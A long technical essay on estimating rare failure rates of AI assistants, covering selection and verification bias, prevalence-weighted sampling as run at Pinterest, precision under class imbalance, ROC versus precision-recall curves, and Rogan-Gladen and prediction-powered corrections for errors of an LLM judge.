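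An error rate is an average over all inputs, so selection by features distorts it even for a perfect model. Zadrozny therefore considers the correction more important in evaluation than in training. She illustrated the correction with donations to a charity, which averaged 15.62. She kept 30% of the donors with lower incomes and 90% of those with higher incomes, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The plain averages were consistently too high because richer people gave more. Dividing by the selection probabilities brought the mean back to 15.62 but slightly increased the variance.

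The developer does not always know these probabilities. Zadrozny proposes estimating them by training a second classifier to predict which cases entered the dataset. This requires no failure labels, only the features of both selected and unselected conversations, which server logs usually contain. The features must include everything that influenced the selection. If staff picked conversations partly by the customer's account type, for example, account type must be one of the features.

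### Selection by flag and verification bias

Suppose a detector flags 800 of the 1,000 failures and 1% of the ordinary conversations, which is 9,990 of them. Reviewers label only the 10,790 flagged conversations. They can calculate precision, which is 800/10,790 or 7.4%, but not sensitivity, which appears to be 100% because they know only about the failures the detector caught. They can tell only that the prevalence is at least 0.08%.

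Weighting can't correct for the unflagged conversations, because they had no chance of selection. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that the size of the resulting error is exactly the total of the quantity of interest over the excluded cases, divided by the population size. In the example, the error is 200/1,000,000, so the estimate is 0.08% when the true prevalence is 0.1%. The formula is little help in practice, because someone who knew the total over the excluded cases would not need the estimate.

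Doctors know this problem as verification bias. Patients with an abnormal scan go on to a biopsy and most of the others go home, so the researchers learn the true state mainly of those who tested positive. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented example with 500 patients:

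| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among the biopsied | Estimated diseased among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only 10% of patients with normal scans were biopsied, compared with 75% of those with abnormal scans. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects for this by weighting each biopsied patient by the inverse of the sampling fraction, which gives a weight of 10 for a normal scan and 1.33 for an abnormal one. The corrected sensitivity is 66.7/116.7, or 57%, and the specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

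It assumes that only the scan influenced who had a biopsy. Under that assumption, precision needs no correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* adds that precision also becomes biased when other information about the patient affects the decision. This would happen if reviewers opened flagged conversations only when the user had also complained. Bias can also arise from checking the two groups by different means, such as using clinicians for flagged conversations and a cheap automatic label for the rest. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for the positives than for the negatives inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

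Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognized verification bias. A later review of 112 studies in major journals found the bias in 54%.

The correction depends heavily on the few misses found among unflagged cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers mention a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no misses and so reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One miss would have made it 70%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had their disease status checked, mostly those with high test results. The true AUC, the chance that a random diseased person scores higher than a random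 healthy one, was 0.75. The corrected estimates averaged 0.758, but the middle 95% of them ran from 0.58 to 0.86. They estimated that such a study is about as precise as a fully checked one with 100 people. Checking more people did not help when the extra checks missed the false negatives.

The developer has the same problem, but worse, because missed failures are only about 1 in 5,000 of the unflagged conversations. Labeling a random 10,000 of the 989,210 would find two on average, each with a weight of about 99. Finding two gives the correct sensitivity estimate of 80%. But about 13% of such samples would contain no misses, giving an estimate of 100%, and about 5% would contain five or more, giving an estimate of 62% or less. Sampling unflagged conversations therefore makes it possible to estimate sensitivity, but the estimate is imprecise. The obvious improvement is to label mostly conversations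 that look suspicious, while giving all the others some chance of being selected.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has run such a design every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues define prevalence there as the share of views that went to content violating a policy, so an item that a million people saw counts a million times as much as an item that one person saw. Each item gets a sampling weight

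w = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

where the score comes from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement. The exponents set how strongly views and risk influence the selection, and both are 1 in production. The probability of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

The small constant ε is the floor, which gives every item some chance of entering the sample. Without it, items with a score of zero could never be sampled, and the estimate would miss any violations among them, just as a review of flagged conversations misses violations that were never flagged. Items with no score yet, such as new uploads, receive a substitute such as the day's median. Because the floor is small, a violation that the models scored near zero would still enter the sample very rarely, and with a very large weight.

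To draw the sample in one pass over tens of millions of items, the system gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −ln(U)/w, and keeps the items with the smallest results. A language model then labels them, and the score has no influence on the label.

The estimate uses a method that Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published in 1943 for samples drawn with replacement, where an item can come up twice. It divides each value by the probability of drawing the item in a single draw, whereas Horvitz and Thompson divide by the probability that the item enters the sample at all. Write C for an item's views, Y for its label (1 for a violation) and p for its draw probability. The ratio form is

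prevalence = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

The system's usual sampling is without replacement, but Dobi and colleagues report that the two versions give similar estimates when the population is large.

With both exponents at 1, p is proportional to views times score (ignoring the floor), so the views cancel and each sampled item counts in proportion to 1/score. Suppose a sample has 500 items with a score of 0.5, of which 100 violate the policy, and 500 with a score of 0.01, of which one does. The raw share of violations is 10.1%. The weighted estimate is (100 × 2 + 1 × 100)/(500 × 2 + 500 × 100) = 300/51,000, or 0.59%. A third of the numerator comes from a single item. Because one item can have this much influence, Pinterest sends the most influential violations to experts when the series jumps.

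Pinterest tracks the effective sample size to watch for uneven weights. The formula is the same as for the 2,000 conversations, with C/p as each item's weight. For the imaginary sample of 1,000 items, the effective sample size is 51,000²/(500 × 2² + 500 × 100²), or about 520.

In production, adding the risk score to the sampling weight raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. In typical configurations, Pinterest can detect changes of about 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. Pinterest can use the same sample to estimate prevalence for each country or part of the site by counting only the views from there.

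Leaning harder on the score is not always better. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items with a violation rate of 0.5% and drew 10,000 at a time:

| Exponent on the score | Violations in the sample | Interval width compared with exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | about 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| 2 | not given | about 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

With an exponent of 4, the sample is full of violations, but the estimate is worse than it would be without the score because a few low-scoring items carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size is about 1% of the actual size. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest exponent that yields enough violations.

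The risk score will also become less accurate as content changes, but this does not bias the estimate, because the formula divides by the probabilities that the sampler actually used. A worse score only makes the estimate less precise for the same number of labels. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the score in the simulation, the bias stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence, while the intervals widened by 27% under moderate drift and 63% under severe drift. The effective sample size hardly changed, because it depends on the weights and not on the number of violations found, which fell by more than half. Pinterest therefore tracks both the effective sample size and the number of violations found. Outside the simulation, Pinterest runs the old and new scores side by side whenever it replaces a scoring model, and has seen modest changes in interval width rather than shifts in the level of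 the estimate. Neither the weighting nor these checks protect against errors in the labels.

### When a model chooses its own training data

In active learning, a model picks the cases that people label next, usually those it finds hardest, and then trains on them. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights that undo this selection. Ordinary importance weights fail here because each pick removes a case from the pool and so changes the chances of the rest. For a pool of N cases, M labels in total, and a probability q of choosing the case that came up at pick m, their weight is

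1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

If the model picks at random, the term in square brackets is zero and every weight is 1. With 1,000 cases and 100 labels, the first case picked gets a weight of 0.19 if it was ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random, and 1.90 if it was half as likely. The method needs some randomness, because a model that always picks the hardest case gives the others no chance of being chosen. The developer can provide it by having the model pick at random some fraction of the time.

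Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the ideal sampler would choose each case with probability proportional to its loss. The ratio of loss to probability would then be the same for every case, so one label would be enough to calculate the average loss over the whole pool. This requires knowing the losses in advance, but the result explains why a good risk score makes the unbiased weighted estimate more precise.

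The weights removed the bias from the estimated loss of a model that was already trained. Using them during training improved linear regression. Neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognize handwritten digits or items of clothing, did about as well as before or slightly worse, although the weighted loss was the better estimate.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two errors that had been canceling each other. A flexible network fits its few training cases too closely, so its training loss understates its loss on new cases. Active selection fills the training set with hard cases, which pushes the training loss up instead. On the digits the two errors were similar in size, so removing one left the other with nothing to offset it. In linear regression there was little overfitting to offset. The harm was small and the networks had little training data, so this result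 is weak grounds for ignoring selection in general. For evaluation, where no fitting takes place, Farquhar and colleagues find that the weights do little harm and usually help, much as Zadrozny had argued.

### Failures with no sampling fraction

Developers also write failures by hand, or search for prompts that make the assistant fail. In *Boundaries of Statistical Inference*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming contrasts probability sampling, which lets a researcher calculate margins of uncertainty from the results, with judgment and convenience sampling. Hand-written failures are judgment samples. Nobody drew them from deployment, so they have no inclusion probability π_k to divide by. A search that runs until it succeeds finds more failures the longer it runs, and the number it finds depends on the attacker's budget and skill as much as on the assistant.

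The offset can be calculated from the two prevalences without the history of each case, but it works only if the failures in the dataset resemble natural ones, and they may not. The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that when researchers collect sick and healthy people separately, the disease status of their subjects is often more clear-cut than in clinical practice. Suppose that 90% of hand-written failures are blatant but only 30% of natural ones are, and that a detector catches 95% of blatant failures and 40% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 89.5% on the hand-written set and 56.5% in deployment. The offset doesn't correct this difference because it adjusts only for how common failures are.

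Weighting by feature could correct the mix of blatant and subtle failures if the developer knew the natural mix and the two sets differed in no other way. To learn the natural mix, the developer would need a probability sample of real failures, which was not available. Weighting also cannot add natural failures that nobody thought to write, and attack prompts that no ordinary user would type should get a weight of zero. Weighting by flag fails too, because it also requires a known chance of selection from the real conversations.

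## Precision and false alarms at the true prevalence, from 1955

Enrichment by label does not change sensitivity or the false positive rate, but most other common measures combine results from both classes, so they change with the class proportions. Suppose a detector flags 90% of failures and 1% of ordinary conversations. The developer tests it on the 2,000 conversations in the enriched dataset, then runs it on all 1,000,000 in deployment.

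| | Enriched dataset | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9,990 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, falls sharply when precision does. Accuracy, the share of all conversations that the detector classifies correctly, rises slightly because almost all conversations in deployment are ordinary.

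Bayes' rule gives the precision at any prevalence η:

precision = (sensitivity × η) / [sensitivity × η + false positive rate × (1 − η)]

With η = 0.001, this is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, recommend plotting the result over a range of prevalences, because the same detector may face different ones in different places. In odds, the formula is

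precision odds = (sensitivity / false positive rate) × prevalence odds

This is the same odds correction as for a predicted probability, applied when the flag is the only thing known about the conversation. Dividing the enriched dataset's odds of 900 to 10 by 999 gives odds of 0.090, which is again a precision of 8.3%. A developer who knows both prevalences can therefore convert the precision on the dataset to the precision at the true prevalence without knowing the other two rates. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a worked example in which precision is 94.4% at a prevalence of 50% and 47.2% at 5%. Converting the rounded 94.4% gives 47.0%.

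In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) compared scores on balanced test data with scores on data in which the largest class was up to ten times as common as the smallest, a mild imbalance compared with the running example. Across 30 medical image classification tasks, accuracy differed by up to 0.41 and F1 by up to 0.46. Thresholds tuned on the balanced data were no longer the best ones, and the predicted probabilities needed recalibrating. A longer study, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports the same three problems.

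### From psychological tests to intrusion alarms

Psychologists faced this problem in tests that sort patients by diagnosis or prognosis. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that an efficient test must allow more correct decisions than the base rates alone. They complained that readers could not easily check this for most published tests.

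The detector in the example fails their standard. A developer who assumed that every conversation was fine would make 1,000 errors per million, while the detector makes 10,090: 9,990 false alarms and 100 missed failures. A detector improves on that assumption only if its true alarms outnumber its false ones, so its precision must exceed 50%.

But counting errors this way treats a missed failure as no worse than a false alarm. Godau and colleagues recommend the expected cost, which gives each error its own price and uses the prevalence in deployment:

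expected cost = η × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − η) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm

The detector catches 900 failures and raises 9,990 false alarms, so it is worth running if missing a failure is more than about 11 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Missing dangerous medical advice seems to exceed that threshold easily.

Stefan Axelsson applied the argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He starts with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Intrusion detectors look for attacks among large amounts of harmless computer activity, and he concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance.

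The odds formula shows why. Raising the example's sensitivity from 90% to a perfect 100% would lift precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lift it to 47.4%. For a precision of 50%, the false positive rate must be

0.9 × 0.001/0.999 = 0.0009, or about 0.09%

which is 900 false alarms among 999,000 ordinary conversations.

### Why a small test set can't measure a low false positive rate

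The enriched dataset has 1,000 ordinary conversations. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.09% would flag 0.9 of them on average. About 41% of such datasets would produce no false alarms, and the developer would calculate a precision of 100%. About 23% would produce two or more, and the developer would calculate a precision of 31% or less. Even if the developer sees no false alarms, the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would put precision at 23%.

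Brabec and colleagues prove that, at any prevalence, the range of possible precisions is no wider than the larger of two margins of error, those of the sensitivity and the false positive rate, each taken as a fraction of its estimate. In one of their examples, the sensitivity is 60%, give or take 6 points, and the false positive rate is 0.1%, give or take 0.05 points. The second margin is small in absolute terms but is half of the estimate. At a prevalence of about 0.15%, the resulting range of precision is 31 percentage points wide.

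Measuring a rare false alarm takes far more controls than the few per failure that were enough to estimate the slopes of a regression. For a standard error of about 10% of the false positive rate, the developer needs to observe about 100 false alarms, which at a rate of 0.09% means about 111,000 ordinary conversations. Brabec and colleagues therefore object to discarding cases to make a test set match the real prevalence. They tested the effect of discarding on an image classifier looking for one kind of lizard, which appeared in 0.1% of the images. To reach a prevalence of 1%, they discarded most of the other images at random, and they repeated this 30 times. The resulting precision-recall curves varied widely, although each test set still had 5,000 images. Keeping every image and converting the precision with the formula avoids this noise.

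To reduce labeling, the developer could run the detector on about 111,000 random conversations from deployment and label only the ones it flags, which would be about 100 failures and 100 false alarms. This measures precision at the true prevalence without any conversion, but it doesn't measure sensitivity. It also relies on correct labels, and correcting for a judge's errors is a separate problem.

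### Reviewer hours per failure found

Precision determines how much work a detector creates. If people review every alarm, the time they spend per failure found is the time per review divided by the precision. With a sensitivity of 90% and five minutes per review, the workload for a million conversations is:

| False positive rate | Alarms | Precision | Reviewer time per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
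| 5% | 50,850 | 1.8% | 4.7 hours |
| 1% | 10,890 | 8.3% | 61 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1,899 | 47.4% | 11 minutes |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90.0% | 6 minutes |

The developer would have used the precision on the enriched dataset to estimate about five minutes of review per failure for the detector with a 1% false positive rate, or about 76 hours for the 900 failures. The review would actually have taken 908 hours. But reviewers reading random conversations would spend 83 hours on each failure they found, so a detector with a precision of 8.3% still saves a great deal of work.

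The average review time per failure can be much lower than the time needed to find each of the last few. Suppose lowering the threshold raises the sensitivity from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. Reviewers find 50 more failures but read 20,030 more conversations, so each extra failure takes 33 hours of review.

Real detectors in a medical competition showed the same drop in precision. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 teams built detectors for early neoplasia, abnormal growth that is or can become cancer, in images of the esophagus. Each detector's precision was measured at the threshold where it caught 90% of the neoplasia images. In the full test set, 3,232 of 26,408 images (12%) showed neoplasia, and the best detector had a precision of 32.0%.

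The organizers also calculated precision at a ratio of 100 normal images to each neoplasia image, which they consider realistic for routine surveillance. To reach this ratio, they kept all the normal images and drew a random sample of the neoplasia images, repeating the draw 1,000 times. The best detector's median precision was 3.5%, close to the 3.3% that the conversion formula predicts from the full test set, and no team reached 4%. At 3.5% precision, a doctor would see about 28 false alarms for every true one. Jaspers and colleagues warn that so many false alarms can erode doctors' trust, tire them and prolong the procedure, which could cancel out the benefit of finding more lesions.

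### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

The best detector in that competition had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.920. An ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and a detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, and the area under it for a detector that guesses equals the prevalence. Enrichment by label does not change the ROC curve, but it raises the precision-recall curve. In the example from *Model validation in machine learning*, the ROC area is 0.934 at both prevalences, while the precision-recall area falls from 0.918 to 0.463.

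Researchers disagree about which curve to use for rare events. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that readers of a ROC curve tend to misjudge how reliable a detector's alarms are. They simulated a detector on 1,000 positive cases and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. At the same point on the ROC curve, it finds 500 positives in both datasets, but false alarms rise from 160 in the balanced data to 1,600 in the imbalanced data, and precision falls from about 75% to about 25%. They also simulated two detectors with the same area under the ROC curve, 0.8, but different areas under the precision-recall curve, because one was much better among the highest scores, where reviewers would start.

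Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve does not conceal precision, because anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate it at each point. They see it as an advantage that the curve does not change with prevalence, since it then describes the detector and not the test set. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on both, and they found that subtracting the prevalence from this area, or dividing the area by it, does not remove the effect of prevalence, because that effect depends on the shape of each detector's curve.

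For users who care mainly about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues recommend the ROC area up to a maximum false positive rate, such as 10%. This partial area also separated Saito and Rehmsmeier's two detectors. But a 10% limit is much too lenient for very rare failures, since it would allow 99,900 false alarms in the running example. It is also too lenient for one of Richardson and colleagues' own examples, in which a researcher can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. Even if all 100 were false alarms, the false positive rate would be about 0.1%.

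McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show exactly how the two areas differ. Set the threshold t at the score of each failure in turn, and average over the failures:

ROC area = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − η) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scoring above t]

Few cases score above a high threshold, so dividing by their share gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking. The ROC area weights all false alarms equally. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two measures should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the failures are. If reviewers can read only the highest-scoring conversations, errors at the top matter most. If a missed failure would do serious harm, the low-scoring failures may matter more.

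They also found that the precision-recall area can favor groups in which the event is more common. In simulations with two groups, at prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing model changes by precision-recall area mostly helped the 5% group. In the more realistic version, the model got worse at ranking cases in the 1% group. Similarly, a developer who pools several kinds of conversation could neglect those where failures are rarest.

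The older advice is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for preferring the precision-recall area, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls the ROC area potentially deceptive under severe imbalance. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area because its users need to limit the share of detections that are false.

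Under either side's argument, it is unsafe to read a precision-recall curve straight from an enriched dataset, because even the ranking of detectors can be wrong. On the enriched dataset, the example's detector has a higher F1 than a more cautious one with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, 0.94 to 0.75. In deployment, the cautious detector has the higher F1, 0.46 to 0.15. Brabec and colleagues show that rankings by area under the precision-recall curve can reverse in the same way. This happened in the esophagus competition, where one team had the highest area on the full test set and another had the highest median area at the 100 to 1 ratio.

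Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, propose calculating precision, F1 and the precision-recall area as if the test set had a chosen reference prevalence. They multiply the number of false alarms by a constant, which is 999 for moving from the enriched dataset to deployment. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of methods for controlling language models' outputs, uses the same adjustment for F1. The reference must be realistic, because Siblini and colleagues found that measures calculated at a reference of 50% ranked models more like the ROC area than like the original precision-based measures on four datasets where positives made up less than 1% of cases. For a detector not yet in use, they suggest the lowest prevalence the developer expects, which gives the worst case for precision.

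The most useful figures for the developer's decision are the sensitivity and false positive rate at the planned threshold, and the precision they imply in deployment. The area under either curve is less useful because it averages over many thresholds that nobody would choose.

### Hard and easy negatives

The conversion formula requires the ordinary conversations in the test set to be a random sample of those in deployment. But developers often prefer hard negatives, which are ordinary cases that resemble failures, such as a conversation in which the assistant correctly tells a nurse what dose of a drug is fatal. Nitarach and colleagues also favored hard negatives in their money-laundering test, in the form of legitimate transactions that looked suspicious.

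Suppose that 2% of ordinary conversations are hard, and that the detector flags 40% of them but only 0.2% of the others. Its false positive rate in deployment is still about 1%. If the developer picks hard conversations for half of the 1,000 controls, the measured false positive rate is 20.1%. The formula then gives a precision in deployment of 0.45% instead of the true 8.3%.

Design weights can correct this if the developer knows how common hard conversations are. Each hard control represents about 40 conversations and each easy one represents 1,958. With these weights, the 200 false alarms among the hard controls and the one expected among the easy controls represent about 9,950 false alarms, or 1% of all ordinary conversations. But one more false alarm among the easy controls would raise the estimate by a fifth. Hand-written hard negatives, like hand-written failures, can't be weighted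 this way.

Easy negatives cause the opposite error. Richardson and colleagues tested a model that predicts where antibodies bind, then added negatives that scored below every positive case. The ROC area rose, while the precision-recall area stayed the same. Suppose the developer adds 9,000 trivial exchanges, such as greetings, to the 1,000 random controls, and the detector flags none of them. There are still 10 false alarms, so the measured precision is still 98.9%. But the false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the formula now predicts a precision of 47.4% in deployment.

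Saito and Rehmsmeier's tests of programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes, show how much the choice of negatives can matter. The negatives in the first test were real microRNA sequences with their letters shuffled, and those in the second were natural sequences that another program had picked out as plausible candidates. MiRFinder's ROC area was 0.992 on the first test and 0.772 on the second. A change in prevalence alone could not have caused this drop, although the positives also differed, coming from several species in one test and a single worm species in the other. RNAmicro had the lowest ROC area of the five programs on the shuffled sequences but the highest on the natural ones. This may be partly because the second test followed a method from RNAmicro's own study.

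## Correcting a failure count for the errors of the judge, from 1978

The estimates so far have assumed correct labels, but developers often use a language model as the judge and count the conversations it flags. Suppose the judge, like the detector in the previous section, has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 10,890 of the million conversations, so the failure rate appears to be 1.089% instead of the true 0.1%.

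Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen a population with an imperfect test, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Let θ be the true failure rate, r the share of conversations that the judge flags, Se its sensitivity and FPR its false positive rate. The flags consist of true alarms and false alarms:

r = Se × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

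θ = (r − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

In the example, the corrected failure rate is (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.00089/0.89, or 0.1%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and other conversations equally often. The adjusted-count method in machine learning uses the same algebra.

### Why the correction is fragile for rare failures

The numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, 1.089% and 1%, so a small error in either can be larger than the difference. The table shows the results when the developer corrects with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% but the judge's real error rates are different. The true failure rate is 0.1% in every row.

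| Real sensitivity | Real false positive rate | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.089% | 0.100% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 1.079% | 0.089% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.189% | 0.212% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.989% | −0.012% |

An error of ten percentage points in the judge's sensitivity changes the corrected failure count by about a tenth, but an error of only 0.1 percentage points in its false positive rate doubles the count or makes it negative.

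The developer estimates these rates from a calibration set of conversations that both people and the judge have labeled. If the set includes 1,000 ordinary conversations, the judge will flag 10 of them on average. In about 42% of such sets, the judge will flag 11 or more, and the corrected rate will be negative.

Negative corrected rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studies language models that recommend items missing from a catalog. For MovieLens, a film dataset, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main result. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignments, also reports the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis.

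The correction is safer within a group where failures are more common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of harm to pregnant women and fetuses in police crash reports, corrects only within a group whose apparent rate is about a thousand times higher than in the whole collection. If the developer had a filter that kept 10,000 conversations, 900 of them failures, the failure rate among these would be 9%, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in the judge's false positive rate would hardly matter. But the developer would need to measure the judge's error rates again within this group and separately estimate how many failures the filter had missed.

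### A judge that reports no failures

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic gate that decides whether a conversation passes reported no failures in a batch of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

No correction can recover the failure rate from that count. With r = 0, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen estimator is −FPR, so the estimate is zero or negative for any useful judge. A gate that never flags anything has a sensitivity and a false positive rate of zero, so the formula gives 0/0. A count of zero is informative only if the developer has separate evidence that the judge catches failures. If its sensitivity were known to be 90%, no flags in 100 random conversations would suggest a failure rate below about 3.3%. This gate had no such record, and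 in another batch it had caught only two of nine recurring problems.

The language model had detected many of the defects. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes caused a conversation to fail. The gate did not use the model's quality scores, and failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The correction therefore depends on the sensitivity of the whole system that produces the count, which can be much lower than that of the model inside it.

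### Why calibration sets can be enriched

A random calibration set would contain too few failures to measure the judge's sensitivity, so developers oversample failures there too, for example by using 1,000 failures and 1,000 ordinary conversations. The Rogan-Gladen estimator remains valid because it uses only the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate from this set, and neither depends on the proportion of failures.

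Methods that use the calibration set's own average do depend on them. One is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It measures how far the judge's rate is from the true rate in the calibration set and subtracts this error from the judge's rate in deployment:

estimate = judge's rate in deployment − (judge's rate in calibration − true rate in calibration)

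In the enriched set, the judge flags 910 of 2,000 conversations, or 45.5%, while the true share of failures is 50%. The judge appears to undercount by 4.5 points, so PPI raises the deployment rate from 1.089% to about 5.6%, when the correct adjustment would lower it to 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of bias in simulations that kept the true accuracy of the test data at 50% and varied that of the calibration data from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, but Rogan-Gladen was not.

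Weighting the calibration set can remove the bias, but the developer must know the weights. Weights of 1 for failures and 999 for other conversations would work, but calculating them requires the prevalence, which the developer is trying to estimate. Enriching by the judge's flag is better. If the developer labels 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations and 1,000 of the 989,110 unflagged ones, the weights are 10.89 and 989.11, which can be calculated without knowing the prevalence. Sampling by a risk score, as Pinterest does, also gives known weights.

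### Rogan-Gladen compared with prediction-powered inference

When the calibration set is a random sample, both methods are valid, and PPI is more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that its variance in large samples is always lower than Rogan-Gladen's unless the judge is perfect. A refinement called PPI++ is more precise still. It starts from the human labels and adjusts them by a multiple λ of the judge's evidence:

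estimate = true rate in calibration + λ × (judge's rate in deployment − judge's rate in calibration)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the value that minimizes the variance.

Chen and colleagues also derived an estimator from the efficient influence function, a statistical tool for finding the lowest variance that a broad class of estimators can reach in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, the developer finds the failure rates among flagged and unflagged conversations in the calibration set, then weights each rate by that group's share of all the data. With the true rates in the running example, this gives 8.26% × 0.01089 + 0.0101% × 0.98911, or 0.1%. In large samples, this estimator is as precise as maximum likelihood and PPI++ with the best λ.

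Chen and colleagues tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous responses. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and 10% of the votes were used for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for the three most precise methods, 35 to 44 for ordinary PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and Rogan-Gladen magnifies errors when J is small because it divides by J.

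The judge in the running example is much stronger, with a J of 0.89, but the failures are much rarer. The next table gives the standard error of each method's estimate when the true failure rate is 0.1%, people label 2,000 conversations, and the judge labels a million.

| Conversations that people label | Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 failures, 1,000 ordinary | Rogan-Gladen | 0.35 |
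| 2,000 at random | Ordinary PPI | 0.22 |
| 2,000 at random | Human labels only | 0.071 |
| 2,000 at random | PPI++ | 0.068 |
| 1,000 flagged, 1,000 unflagged | Failure shares by flag | 0.033 |

Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI are less precise here than ignoring the judge, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its true alarms add information. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.08, but then it gains little from the judge. Sampling by flag does best because it concentrates the human labels where failures are common. Its standard error is still a little misleading, because about nine in ten samples would contain no missed failures and give an estimate near 0.09%, while a single missed failure would roughly double the estimate.

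### Intervals and the division of labels

Lee and colleagues calculate intervals for the Rogan-Gladen estimator from an approximate variance. Let n be the number of conversations that only the judge labels, and let m_F and m_N be the numbers of failures and non-failures in the calibration set. The variance is

[r(1 − r)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m_F + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m_N] / (Se − FPR)²

Adding judge labels shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on the human labels. To improve the intervals in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each class when they estimate the judge's error rates.

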